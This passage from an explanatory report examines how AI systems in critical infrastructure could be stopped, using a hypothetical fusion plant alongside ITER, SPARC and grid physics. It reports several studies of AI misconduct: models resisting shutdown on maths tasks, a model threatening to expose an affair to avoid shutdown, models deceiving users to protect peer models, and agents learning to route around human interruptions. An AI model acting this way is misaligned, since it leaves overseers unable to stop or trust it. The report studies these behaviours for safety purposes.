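However the system was stopped, the staff have to remove the cause before restarting it. If a breaker cuts the link between trading and maintenance and reconnects it after 15 minutes, the loop will resume, because the trading agent's requests are still queued, the forecasting agent still predicts few outages, and the power already sold still has to be delivered. Gruetzemacher calls the missing step threat neutralisation. For an accident, it may be as simple as disabling the mechanism that let the agents coordinate. At the plant, the staff would also have to clear the queue, carry out the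 overdue inspections and change the rule that let prices influence inspections. Gruetzemacher recommends restarting in a restricted safe mode until people have checked that the problem is gone.

Neutralising an adversary is much harder, because relaxing the restrictions may let it start again. The surest approach would be to leave the restrictions in place indefinitely or replace the affected computers and network equipment. Gruetzemacher doubts that anyone would do this unless the damage approached the scale of an existential threat.

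His framework doesn't cover how to detect an incident or verify what kind it is, which he acknowledges as a limitation. He also notes that a major incident would probably cross borders, and that no government could then manage it without cooperating with other countries or intruding on their sovereignty.

### Measures of last resort

Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined what options might remain if an AI system had spread around the world and posed an imminent catastrophic threat. Writing for RAND, an American research organisation, he considered only measures the United States could conceivably take alone and at short notice.

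One option is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the ground so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics. The pulse can induce 500 volts in a wire one centimetre long, but a windowless building with metal siding would cut the field inside to about a tenth. A single detonation produces a strong field over roughly 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 detonations. The detonations would cripple power grids that people need, other countries might mistake them for a nuclear first strike, and no one can know in advance how well the pulse would work against protected data centres.

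Another is to shut down the internet. Vermeer looked at three ways to do it:

- **Withdrawing routes.** The large backbone companies could stop announcing how to reach their networks. The government would need control of nearly all of them at once, and many are outside the United States.
- **Disabling the domain name system.** This system translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its 13 root servers, and nine of the twelve are based in the United States. Stored copies would keep most lookups working for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
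- **Disconnecting physical links.** More than 1,000 exchange points and over 600 active or planned undersea cables carry traffic between networks. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private links would remain.

Any of these would slow an AI's spread but leave it on the machines it already occupied, and people would have to coordinate the clean-up without the internet. Vermeer's remaining option is to release specialised AI tools, either to use up the computing resources the rogue system needs or to find and delete it. He regards these tools as speculative and warns that people might lose control of them too.

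Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable or effective, and that planning before a crisis and preventing one matter more. Gruetzemacher reaches similar conclusions about planning, but his assessment is not fully independent, because he reviewed Vermeer's paper and builds on it. Vermeer's finding also covers only global measures. He deliberately excluded cutting power to particular data centres and isolating parts of a network, though he thinks both are probably critical to any overall strategy. A network confined to one plant and its suppliers would normally call for those narrower measures.

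### Learning from interruptions

An agent can come to avoid being stopped just by learning from its results. In 2016 Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong gave the example of a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse or carry boxes in from outside. Carrying is more important, so suppose it earns 10 points and sorting earns 6. It rains half the time, and whenever it rains a person switches the robot off and brings it inside to keep it dry, so it earns nothing. Going outside then averages 5 points, less than sorting, so the robot learns to stay inside, which the person didn't intend.

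Orseau and Armstrong called an agent safely interruptible if, despite the interruptions, it still learns what would be best if nobody interrupted it. Whether it does so depends on the learning rule. Two standard rules estimate the value of an action from the reward it brings and the value of what comes next:

Q-learning: value = reward + value of the best next action

Sarsa: value = reward + value of the next action actually taken

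(The full rules also reduce the weight of later rewards and adjust each estimate gradually.) When the robot steps outside, the best next action is to carry boxes, worth 10. On rainy days the person forces a different action, worth 0. Q-learning still values stepping outside at 10, while Sarsa averages the 10 and the 0 to get 5. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible, as long as the interruptions leave the agent enough chances to try its options. Sarsa needs a small change to be safely interruptible.

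In a system of many agents, each agent can also learn from interruptions to the others. Suppose the plant's staff often halt the maintenance agent on Fridays, when they review its decisions. Nobody interrupts the trading agent, but its Friday requests to the maintenance agent fail, so it learns to send them on Thursdays. It has learned to work around human oversight of a different agent, and a test of how it responds to being interrupted itself would not reveal this.

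El Mahdi El Mhamdi and colleagues studied this problem in 2017, looking for a learning process in which interruptions never affect how agents update their estimates. Some conditions on the learning rule ensure this when every agent can see what all the others do. They are not enough when each agent sees only its own actions, because it cannot tell another agent's interruption from a change in the world. The remedy is to let agents detect interruptions and exclude the affected experience from their learning. At the plant, five suppliers would have to recognise the same signal and discard the same records.

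These proofs concern agents that learn by trial and error under specified rules. An agent built on a large language model may not update its model while it works, but it can keep notes. A note that requests fail on Fridays could have the same effect, and the proofs would not cover it.

### Reasons to resist

An agent that plans ahead may have a reason to resist even the first time someone tries to stop it. In 2024 the philosopher Elliott Thornley analysed an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, make it less likely to be pressed, or press it. Suppose the agent values continuing at 10 and shutdown at 0, and the button has a 50 per cent chance of being pressed if the agent does nothing. Leaving the button alone is then worth 5, and lowering the chance to 10 per cent is worth 9. Thornley proved that, under six assumptions, an agent that prefers to continue will reliably interfere, while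 one that prefers shutdown will press the button.

One assumption is that the agent's preferences depend only on what happens after any tampering with the button, not on whether it tampered. If the agent lost 5 points for tampering, tampering would be worth only 4 points, and the agent would leave the button alone. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, notes that some natural replies to Thornley depend on rejecting this assumption, while others do not.

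Thorstad also questions the broader argument that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to preserve itself. An agent may have several goals, including respect for what people want, and survival might help one while harming another. Many goals would also suffer in a catastrophe that destroyed humanity. He is disputing the claim that AI systems would resist shutdown while causing such a catastrophe. The objection about catastrophe is weaker for an agent at a power station, because the agent could resist shutdown without destroying anything its goals depend on.

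### Tests of shutdown resistance

In the most comprehensive test that Thorstad discusses, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI capabilities, gave 13 leading models a series of maths problems. Partway through, the models learned that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

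An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced the rate of resistance to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. When the researchers added that shutdown came first even if it interrupted the task, Grok 4 still resisted 67 per cent of the time. Telling it that shutdown took priority over every other instruction reduced the rate to 2 per cent.

Thorstad does not find the original result surprising, because the models had a task to finish and no reason to think that shutdown would do more than interrupt it. A team at Google DeepMind found that three leading models stopped resisting when told how to comply, which was to keep asking for the next problem. The models also stopped resisting when told that they were about to be wiped and replaced by a more capable system. A model trying to preserve itself should have resisted more, so confusion about the task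 seems a better explanation for much of the original behaviour.

Thorstad adds that when the models were instructed to comply, the remaining resistance came largely from one of the 13, and he warns against drawing broad conclusions from a single task in which resistance did no harm. He also recounts Anthropic's 2025 test in which Claude 4 read fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. This threat looks more like a deliberate attempt to avoid shutdown than the behaviour in the maths test does, but the scenario was also artificial.

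A low rate of resistance matters more in a group of agents than in a single agent. If each of 100 agents complies with a stop command 98 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all of them comply is only about 13 per cent. On average, two would keep running. If the agents were copies of one model, their failures would be less independent, and an ambiguous command might stop nearly all of them or almost none.

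### Models that protect other models

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026) reports tests of whether one model would protect another. According to Fortune (2026), researchers from two University of California campuses gave models a task that, if completed, would lead to a second model being shut down. The test environment included information about their past interactions with the second model. Dawn Song, the Berkeley computer scientist who led the work, told Fortune that the prompt did not mention protecting the other model.

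All eight models in the published version, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, acted to protect the peer in at least some cases by deceiving their users or interfering with the shutdown. The highest rate was 99 per cent. Models protected cooperative peers more often, but they also protected peers they recognised as uncooperative. They were more likely to protect themselves when a peer was present, so testing a model alone could underestimate its resistance in a group.

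These results do not show why the models behaved this way. They might have treated the history of cooperation as a hint about what the user wanted, or continued the kind of story that history suggests. A natural follow-up would repeat the DeepMind team's approach by explaining clearly why the peer has to stop and how to carry out the shutdown.

The test matters for any plan that puts one AI system in charge of stopping another. If the plant used a language model to decide when to shut down the maintenance agent, months of shared records would give that model the kind of history the researchers supplied. The plant can still use the model to raise an alarm, but a simple program that the model cannot change should carry out the stop, and the night-shift engineer should have a switch she can operate herself.

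## What happens if the AI controlling a fusion reactor is switched off?

The night-shift engineer at the fusion plant won't disturb the plasma by stopping the agents that forecast demand, trade electricity, schedule repairs and monitor the network. If the plasma-control agent stopped during a run and no other controller took over, the fusion reaction would soon die out on its own, so no runaway reaction would endanger the neighbourhood. But the collapsing plasma could melt parts of the machine around it, and the grid would lose the plant's output without warning.

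### Sensors, coils and a fast loop

A tokamak is a ring-shaped device that holds plasma with magnetic fields. Large coils produce a strong field along the ring. An electric current through the plasma, often millions of amperes, twists the field so that it keeps the heat in. Other coils position and shape the plasma. Operators heat the plasma with microwaves or beams of fast atoms and fuel it with gas or frozen pellets.

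Engineers stretch the plasma vertically because a tall plasma performs better than a round one. The coils that stretch it also make it unstable, because if the plasma rises slightly, they pull it further up. Currents in the metal wall slow this movement but do not stop it, so a controller has to keep pushing the plasma back. It repeatedly reads magnetic sensors around the vessel, estimates the plasma's position, compares it with the target, and adjusts the coil voltages.

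*Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (Rothstein, Farre-Kaga et al., 2025) lists the speeds of the sensors and controls on DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego. Measurements of the plasma's current and shape arrive in less than a millisecond, while full temperature and density profiles take about 20 milliseconds. Gas valves affect the plasma within a millisecond, heating takes about 10 milliseconds, and the mirrors that aim the microwaves take about 100. The control system therefore runs several loops at different speeds. Rothstein says in SciTechDaily's *Princeton AI Tames Fusion Plasma Hotter Than the Sun* that a focused human operator responds in seconds.

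### What AI has controlled so far

Tokamaks ran for decades on conventional controllers, which engineers design from equations. In 2022 Jonas Degrave and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center replaced one with a neural network. They trained it in a simulator by reinforcement learning, trial and error in which a program earns a score for good results. The network then ran TCV, a tokamak in Lausanne, by setting the voltages of 19 coils 10,000 times a second. It held several plasma shapes and briefly kept two separate plasmas in the vessel at once. DeepMind's follow-up, *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (2023), reports better accuracy and shorter training but acknowledges that the method still had significant drawbacks compared with conventional control.

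In 2024 Jaemin Seo and colleagues used AI at the DIII-D tokamak to avoid tearing instabilities, in which the magnetic field breaks and reconnects, letting heat leak out. Their model forecast the instability up to 300 milliseconds ahead. The controller adjusted the heating beams and the plasma's shape to keep the predicted risk below a chosen threshold.

Researchers have since extended both lines of work. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) reports that a neural network controlled DIII-D's magnets and reached its targets from the first discharge, without further tuning. *An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control* (2026) describes a network that shaped the plasma precisely in experiments at TCV but is not yet in routine use.

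Rothstein and colleagues built a common framework, called PACMAN, for running several AI models on DIII-D. They describe five applications:

| Task | What the AI adjusts | Time the model needs | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding a target pressure and an internal heat barrier | Beams and microwaves | 0.8 ms | 50 ms |
| Avoiding tearing instabilities | Microwave mirrors | 0.6 ms | 10 ms |
| Predicting bursts at the plasma's edge | Nothing directly | 0.2 ms | 2 ms |
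| Suppressing waves driven by fast particles | Beams | 0.65 ms | 5 ms |
| Controlling temperature, density and rotation profiles | Beams, microwaves and gas | 15 ms | 20 ms |

These are all narrow AI systems, and small ones. The main tool for installing them limits each file to about three megabytes.

The effect of switching off an AI controller depends on its place in the control system. PACMAN sits above conventional programs that work out commands for individual beams and power supplies. Other programs have to handle sudden vertical movements of the plasma, which PACMAN would be too slow to catch. If engineers switched PACMAN off, the plasma might perform worse or become unstable, but the coils would still have a controller. A network like Degrave's sets the coil voltages itself, so switching it off would leave nothing steering the plasma.

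In present fusion machines, the danger comes from losing control, whether or not the controller uses AI. These machines could go back to conventional programs if the AI were switched off. A future plant may not have that option. Rothstein and colleagues want AI controllers partly because these can reach operating conditions where conventional ones fail. A plant that earned its money in such conditions could not switch to a conventional program and stay at full power.

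PACMAN also prohibits the kind of coupling that produced the inspection loop. Its controllers cannot exchange data, and if two send conflicting commands, neither command takes effect. They can still affect each other through the plasma, because one controller's heating changes the temperatures that another reads.

If a sensor that a controller needs fails, the controller sends no command. Rothstein and colleagues chose this as a precaution, but they concede that doing nothing can be more dangerous than a bad action. They suggest that a later version could start a prepared shutdown sequence instead.

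Google DeepMind is working with Commonwealth Fusion Systems, an American company that is building a tokamak called SPARC. Commonwealth Fusion Systems' *Google DeepMind and CFS take fusion to the next level* describes TORAX, DeepMind's open-source plasma simulator, as the foundation of the work. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind partners with fusion startup* (2025), the partners would use TORAX to plan SPARC's operation and test whether DeepMind's software could help run the machine. At that time, Commonwealth Fusion Systems expected to turn SPARC on fully in late 2026 or early 2027.

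No fusion plant supplies a grid today. No fusion experiment has yet produced more electricity than it consumes, according to Antena 3's *Miliarde de dolari pentru a prinde „Soarele într-o sticlă”*, a Romanian report based on the Financial Times. *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (Neuhauser, 2026) reported in September that Helion, which aims to supply Microsoft by 2028, has begun to hedge on its timeline. ITER, the large international tokamak under construction in France, expects its first plasma in 2034 and energy-producing reactions in 2039. The best available figures for losing control of a power-plant-sized plasma therefore come from design studies and simulations, checked against smaller machines.

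### Losing the controller mid-pulse

Suppose the plasma-control agent sets the coil voltages directly in a machine like ITER, where the plasma will carry 15 million amperes at full power. Someone shuts down the agent, and the voltages stay at their last settings.

The plasma starts to drift. While the drift is small, it grows exponentially:

z = z₀ × exp(t / τ)

Here z₀ is the initial displacement, t is the time since control stopped, and τ is the time the displacement takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7. If τ were 10 milliseconds, a displacement of 1 millimetre would reach 10 centimetres in about 46 milliseconds. τ varies considerably with the plasma's shape and its distance from the wall, and is usually longer in large machines with thick walls.

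If the plasma touches the wall or otherwise becomes unstable, it can suddenly lose confinement, which is called a disruption. A disruption begins with a thermal quench, in which the plasma loses its heat. Ekmark, Hoppe and colleagues (2025) simulated quenches in SPARC that last roughly 0.1 to 1 millisecond in *Runaway electron generation in disruptions mitigated by deuterium and noble gas injection*. *Coupled 2-D MHD and runaway electron fluid simulations of SPARC disruptions* (2025) cites estimates as short as 0.05 milliseconds. A controller that runs every 20 milliseconds would miss the whole quench between two cycles, so even a working AI can help only before the quench starts.

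ITER's plasma will hold about 350 megajoules of heat, according to *Modelling of shattered pellet injection experiments on the ASDEX Upgrade tokamak* (2023). Ten litres of petrol contain about as much energy, but the plasma's heat is dangerous because it could be released so quickly. If that took one millisecond, the average power would be 350 gigawatts, roughly seven times France's average electricity consumption.

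A cold plasma conducts electricity poorly, so its current then collapses too, which is called the current quench. This releases up to another 1,000 megajoules stored in the magnetic field. ITER's engineers want the quench to last 50 to 150 milliseconds, because a shorter or longer one could put too much heat or force on the structure.

The falling current also creates a strong electric field, which can accelerate some electrons to nearly the speed of light. These runaway electrons knock others loose, which accelerate in turn. *Plasma steering to avoid disruptions in ITER and tokamak power plants* (Boozer, 2021) gives a rule of thumb that each million amperes of lost current multiplies the number of energetic electrons by ten. If nothing removed them, a fall of 10 million amperes would multiply them 10 billion times. The problem is therefore much worse in a machine with a large current than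 in a small experiment.

Boozer estimates that runaway electrons could cause unacceptable melting if they carried 1.9 million amperes into a broad area of the wall, or 300,000 amperes into a small one. ITER's limit is 150,000 amperes. *Runaway electron generation in ITER mitigated disruptions with improved physics models* (2026) found that planned countermeasures could keep ITER below its limits in plasmas without nuclear fuel. But in full-current plasmas of deuterium and tritium, the forms of hydrogen that ITER will use as fuel, the runaway current consistently exceeded a million amperes.

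By then the fusion reaction is over. Ekmark and colleagues assume it ends with the thermal quench, before most of the damage from runaway electrons could happen. ITER's wall will be made of tungsten, which has the highest melting point of any metal (3,422°C), but ITER's *Disruption mitigation* warns that the wall could still melt and that repairs would then halt operation for long periods.

### Why the reaction cannot run away

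People often assume that a fusion reactor without its controller would overheat like a damaged fission reactor. In a fission reactor, each splitting nucleus releases neutrons that can split others, and this chain reaction can accelerate if nothing absorbs enough of them. Fusion has no such chain. As WKMS's *Fusion power inches closer as Tennessee issues nation’s first license* (2026) explains, it does not carry fission's risk of a runaway reaction leading to a meltdown.

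Fusion has some positive feedback because the reaction heats the plasma. Of the 500 megawatts that ITER should produce, 100 would stay in the plasma as heat, twice the 50 megawatts that operators can add from outside. But the reaction fades quickly when confinement gets worse. Boozer calculates that fusion power generally falls with the fourth power of the plasma current, so halving the current would reduce the power from 500 megawatts to about 31. A plasma that got too hot or dense would reach a stability limit and probably disrupt. The vessel also contains only enough fuel for a few seconds.

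Several hazards remain after the plasma has gone. Neutrons make the surrounding structure radioactive, so it keeps giving off some heat, though much less than the core of a fission plant of similar power. Superconducting magnets also hold far more energy than the plasma. ITER's main ring of coils will store about 41,000 megajoules. If part of a coil warmed up and lost its superconductivity, protection circuits would have to drain that energy safely.

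Tritium is radioactive, with a half-life of about 12 years, and because it is a form of hydrogen, it can seep through hot metal and become part of water. Switching off the plasma-control agent would not release tritium, but a disruption that damaged the vessel might, as might a failure in the ventilation and filters that contain it. If an operator connected one AI to both the plasma and the ventilation, that AI would therefore be much harder to switch off.

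Disruptions are mainly a problem for tokamaks. A stellarator, another ring-shaped device, twists its field with specially shaped external coils and does not need a large current through the plasma. Boozer argues that stellarators can be robust against disruptions and runaway electrons. He has long favoured them, but the physical difference is real. In September 2026, Tennessee issued the first US licence for a fusion power plant to Type One Energy, which plans a 400-megawatt stellarator by 2034.

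### An orderly stop needs steering

Operators can avoid a disruption by ramping the plasma down, gradually reducing its current, heat and density. Boozer cites a review that found ITER would need at least 60 seconds to do this from full current, even under ideal conditions. Some emergencies leave only about 30 milliseconds. A controller that makes corrections every 20 milliseconds could make about 3,000 rounds of them during a 60-second ramp-down, but only about one in such an emergency.

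Part of the delay comes from electrical limits. The plasma current links a magnetic flux of up to 75 volt-seconds inside ITER's vessel, and operators can apply no more than 12 volts around the vessel to remove it. Removing the full amount therefore takes at least 6.25 seconds. The external coils can also change only slowly, and their fields take 0.6 seconds to reach the plasma. Operators cannot directly turn off the heat from the fusion reaction, so they must keep the plasma centred while its pressure falls in ways they only partly control.

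The controller also has to reduce the plasma current no faster than gas can leave the plasma, because a tokamak tends to disrupt if its density exceeds a limit proportional to the current. If a plasma at 80 per cent of this limit lost 30 per cent of its current before its density changed, it would be at 0.8 / 0.7, or about 114 per cent, of the new limit.

Ramping down is hard in practice too. In *Learning Plasma Dynamics and Robust Rampdown Trajectories with Predict-First Experiments at TCV*, Wang, Pau and colleagues (2025) note that most disruptions in a record-breaking campaign at JET, a large British tokamak that has since closed, happened while operators were ending the pulse. When the operators raised the current by about 15 per cent in one type of plasma, the share of pulses that disrupted rose from about 20 to 50 per cent.

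An orderly stop therefore means relying for another minute on the controller that people want to switch off. This is tolerable if the agent has an ordinary fault in, say, its cost calculations. It is much harder to accept if the staff suspect that the agent is working against them. They would then have to choose between trusting it for 3,000 more corrections and accepting a disruption now.

Wang and colleagues got some of the benefit of AI without putting it in charge of the stop. They trained a model of TCV's behaviour on 311 earlier ramp-downs, of which only five came from the high-performance conditions that interested them. The model could simulate about 10,000 ramp-downs a second. A reinforcement-learning program used it to search for a sequence of current, shape and heating changes that would work despite errors and uncertainty. People then entered the sequence into TCV's ordinary control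 system by hand.

The unoptimised sequence had disrupted with about 80,000 amperes still flowing and 4 kilojoules of heat in the plasma. The new sequences aimed for 40,000 amperes and 0.5 kilojoules. One early attempt lost vertical control because a small error in the gap between plasma and wall made the instability grow about ten times faster. The researchers added such errors to the training, and later pulses with similar errors kept vertical control. The team then ended five high-performance pulses in a row at low current and energy. Two of these ran at a current 20 per cent higher, where the team had no ramp-down data, and a heating beam failed during one of the two.

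The experiment had only nine pulses, two of which were used to fix a software fault, so Wang and colleagues urge caution about the statistics. The sequences were also fairly simple, and Wang and colleagues suspect that a human expert with the same simulator might find similar ones. Simple sequences would help with shutdown, since staff can check and store them long before they need them. But to follow a stored sequence, the control system still needs working sensors and something to steer the coils.

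### Protection without steering

If no orderly stop is possible, a separate system can make the disruption less harmful. ITER's fires frozen pellets of hydrogen and neon, about the size of wine corks, at more than 1,800 kilometres an hour. They shatter against an angled surface just before they enter the plasma. Neon turns the plasma's energy into light, which spreads the heat over the whole wall instead of a few spots. Hydrogen raises the density, so that electrons collide too often to run away.

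When ITER's disruption mitigation system detects a dangerous disruption, it triggers a milder one within milliseconds, and it can do so without the plasma-control agent. It does not steer the plasma or save the pulse. Jachmich, Lehnen and colleagues (2025) report in *ITER Disruption Mitigation System Design and Application Strategy* that the design passed its final review in 2024. ITER will require the system whenever the plasma current exceeds 12 million amperes.

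The pellets need a trigger, and disruption detectors make mistakes. Boozer cites a predictor at DIII-D that was about 95 per cent reliable just before a disruption and much less reliable at longer notice. If one pulse in ten were heading for a disruption, a detector that caught 95 per cent of them would miss 50 in every 10,000 pulses. Boozer thinks even one unmitigated disruption in 10,000 pulses could seriously affect ITER's mission. To get down to one, the detector would have to catch 99.9 per cent, and the pellets would have to work every time. When people switch the controller off deliberately, the same switch can fire the pellets, so no prediction is needed.

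SPARC will start with a simpler system that injects gas. It will also have a coil that works without any detection or command. The collapse of the plasma current drives a current in the coil, and the coil's field scatters the runaway electrons before they can multiply. Earlier simulations suggest that the coil would reduce the runaway current by several million amperes. Ekmark and colleagues left the coil out of their study to see how well injection works alone. With deuterium and tritium in the plasma, injection gave acceptable results only near the largest amount of deuterium that the system could deliver.

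Researchers still disagree about how far engineers have solved the problem. *Aligning Thermal and Current Quenches with a High Density Low-Z Injection* (2025) states that nobody has firmly established a practical solution. Boozer wrote before ITER replaced the beryllium in its planned wall with tungsten, which relaxed some of the requirements, according to Jachmich and colleagues. In its first campaign, ITER will test different ways of firing the pellets at lower currents, where a failure should not damage the wall.

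### Fission plants and power grids

A tokamak has a safe state, but reaching it can be difficult. Fission plants and power grids are hard to stop for quite different reasons.

| System | Safe state | Time to reach it | What must keep running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokamak like ITER | No plasma, magnets discharged, tritium contained | About a minute for an orderly stop of the plasma, tens of milliseconds for an emergency stop | Steering until the plasma ends, then magnet protection, some cooling and tritium containment |
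| Fission plant | Chain reaction stopped and fuel cool | Seconds for the chain reaction, a day or more to cool the reactor | Cooling, for years in the case of spent fuel |
| Power grid | None that is harmless when off | Not applicable | A match between supply and demand at every moment |

In many fission reactors, electromagnets hold neutron-absorbing rods above the core. If the magnets lose power, the rods fall in and stop the chain reaction within seconds, without any action by a controller. But the fragments of split nuclei are radioactive, and shutting down the reactor doesn't stop them from producing heat.

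In the 1940s the physicists Katharine Way and Eugene Wigner worked out an approximation for this decay heat. A common form of it is:

P / P₀ = 0.066 × [t^−0.2 − (t + T)^−0.2]

P₀ is the reactor's power before shutdown, P is the decay heat, t is the time since shutdown and T is how long the reactor had been running, both in seconds. A year is about 31.6 million seconds. One hour (3,600 seconds) after shutdown, the first term in the brackets is 0.194 and the second is 0.032, which gives 0.066 × 0.162, or about 1.1 per cent. For a reactor that produced 3,000 megawatts of heat for a year, the formula gives:

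| Time after shutdown | Share of full power | Decay heat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 6.4% | 192 MW |
| 1 minute | 2.7% | 81 MW |
| 1 hour | 1.1% | 32 MW |
| 1 day | 0.5% | 14 MW |
| 30 days | 0.1% | 4 MW |

The heat one hour after shutdown is enough to boil away about 50 tonnes of water an hour. At Fukushima in 2011, the operating reactors shut down as intended when the earthquake struck. The tsunami then knocked out most of the power for cooling, and three cores melted over the following days. An AI that controlled only the chain reaction in such a plant would be easy to switch off safely, but one that ran the cooling pumps would need a replacement ready.

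A power grid stores very little electricity in its wires, so generators have to produce what customers use at every moment. If supply falls short, the generators slow down, and the grid's frequency falls with them. Just after a loss, the frequency f changes at about this rate:

rate of fall = f × shortfall / (2 × energy stored in the spinning generators)

If a 400-megawatt fusion plant loses its output in a plasma disruption, the frequency of a 50-hertz grid with 160 gigajoules stored in its spinning machines starts to fall by 50 × 0.4 / (2 × 160), or about 0.06 hertz a second. At that rate, it would take about 16 seconds to fall by one hertz, and reserve power stations normally respond well before then.

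Switching off an AI that helps run the grid would not black it out immediately. Turbines have governors that add power when the frequency falls, and automatic relays protect the lines. But governors only correct small mismatches between supply and demand, and someone still has to decide which stations will meet the evening's demand. If the frequency drops to around 49 hertz, many grids begin disconnecting customers to keep the rest of the grid running. After a complete blackout, operators have to start a few stations that can run without outside power, then reconnect customers in blocks, matching supply to demand at each step. This can take many hours.

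The hazards combine if many plants use the same software. Suppose ten 400-megawatt tokamaks on this grid ran the same plasma-control agent, and its supplier withdrew it from all of them at once. The grid would lose 4 gigawatts, and its frequency would fall by 1 hertz in about 1.6 seconds, perhaps too fast for the reserves to respond. To switch the agent off without a blackout, the operators would have to ramp the plants down one at a time while other power stations took over the load. The agent would keep running each plant until its turn came.

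## Why might people keep a dangerous system running?

Grid operators could ramp down ten fusion plants one at a time, but only if someone ordered it. A company may have the legal right to stop an AI system, a working switch and staff who know how to use it, and still leave the system on because stopping it would cost too much. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, observe that dependence can weaken control in this way while formal authority stays the same. They would judge control by whether people could manage without the system.

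Of the six properties that make a system hard to unplug, dependence requires the least from the AI. People can come to depend on a simple program with no goals or defences just because it is useful.

### How dependence builds

Suppose the fusion plant makes 400 megawatts and sells its power at $60 a megawatt-hour. When the plant starts using the plasma-control agent, it keeps the conventional program that the agent replaced, which can maintain 90 per cent of full output. Operators practise with that program every month. Stopping the agent would reduce output by 40 megawatts, which is $57,600 a day in lost sales.

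The agent performs better than the old program, so engineers move the plasma into conditions that only the agent can handle. Managers drop the monthly practice because each session reduces output. Two operators who knew the old program retire, and the company does not replace them. Meanwhile, a heating company connects 20,000 homes to the plant, and a nearby hospital scraps its boiler. After five years, stopping the agent means stopping the plant, even if the agent is no more dangerous than it was on its first day. A shutdown would lose $576,000 a day in sales and leave homes cold.

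Nobody in this story chose to become dependent. The hospital's manager did not know that the plant had stopped practising without the agent, and the plant's managers did not know about the boiler. The harm an outage would cause can therefore grow without anyone seeing its full extent, much as the inspection loop did.

Sotala's *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* describes the same process across a whole society. In its "gradual takeover" scenario, companies, governments and individuals hand over functions to narrow AI systems, and upgrades later make some of those systems general. People know the arrangement is risky, but by then they have built much else around the systems, which are profitable and work well. Because the danger arises after people have come to depend on the systems, those who made the early decisions had less reason to refuse.

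### What AI runs today

Most publicly described uses of AI in critical infrastructure are advisory. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began regularly running an AI forecasting model alongside its conventional one in February 2025, and electricity companies use weather forecasts to predict wind and solar output. At Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant in California, staff use a generative AI tool to search technical documents, but it does not control the reactor. PJM, which runs the largest power grid in the United States, announced in 2025 that it would work with Google on AI tools to process applications from new power stations faster.

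Some AI systems also have direct control, mostly over bounded tasks. Tesla's Autobidder software automatically trades the output of large batteries, including one at Hornsdale in South Australia. Advice can also turn into control. In 2016 an AI system recommended cooling settings for Google's data centres, and operators applied them. By 2018 a newer version was adjusting the cooling itself, partly because applying the recommendations took operators so much effort. Google kept limits that the AI could not override, and operators could return to ordinary control at any time.

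In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia and several other countries advised against letting large language models make safety decisions in industrial control systems. The fusion plant's network is therefore well ahead of common practice. But operators seldom publish how much authority they give their software, so these examples don't show how widespread direct control is.

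People can come to depend on an AI even if it only gives advice. Sotala imagines an AI that officially only advises a corporation but has never been wrong, so nobody wants to risk their job by going against it. He calls such a system "confined but effectively in control". An engineer at the plant will have to explain herself if she rejects the agent's advice and causes an outage, but she can point to the agent's record if she follows advice that turns out to be bad.

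### What two outages cost

Two recent failures give some idea of what it costs to lose a service suddenly. AI caused neither of them.

On 28 April 2025 mainland Spain and Portugal lost all their electricity. *28 April 2025 Blackout*, published by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, attributes this to a combination of factors, including oscillations, poor voltage control and generators that disconnected in a cascade. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) lists three large losses of generation in south-west Spain, totalling about 2,000 megawatts. Spain's alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnected just 24 seconds after the first loss. Some equipment that could have lowered the voltage was still unconnected, and operators, who switched it by hand, could not connect it in time.

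Spain lost 25,638 megawatts of demand and Portugal 5,900, according to the trade publication Digital Substation. Restarting took much longer than the collapse. Portugal had two power stations that could start without outside electricity. Both failed at first, then succeeded at 16:11 and 17:26, ENTSO-E (2025) reports. Portugal's transmission grid was restored shortly after midnight, and Spain's at about four in the morning. Nearly 60 million people live in the two countries, and the last of them got their power back after around 17 hours, according to UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026).

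Estimates of the economic damage vary:

| Source | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Spain's economy minister, two days later | Up to €800 million for Spain |
| CaixaBank Research | Less than €400 million for Spain |
| Spain's economy ministry, later | About €200 million for Spain |
| Bank of Portugal | Activity in Portugal down by about 15 per cent on the day |

The Spanish minister called his figure a preliminary upper limit, according to Catalan News' *Spain estimates blackout losses at up to €800m* (2025). CaixaBank Research estimated that household consumption fell by 15 per cent. Since consumption is about 55 per cent of Spain's GDP, this would cut the day's GDP by 0.15 × 0.55, or about 8 per cent. The European Conservative's *Spain’s Government Downplays Blackout’s True Economic Impact* gives the ministry's lower figure but disputes it because of losses that companies reported. The Portuguese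 figure, from Lusa's *Portugal* (2025), measures activity through indicators such as lorry traffic and energy use. A fall in spending is also a poor measure of harm to people who rely on breathing machines at home.

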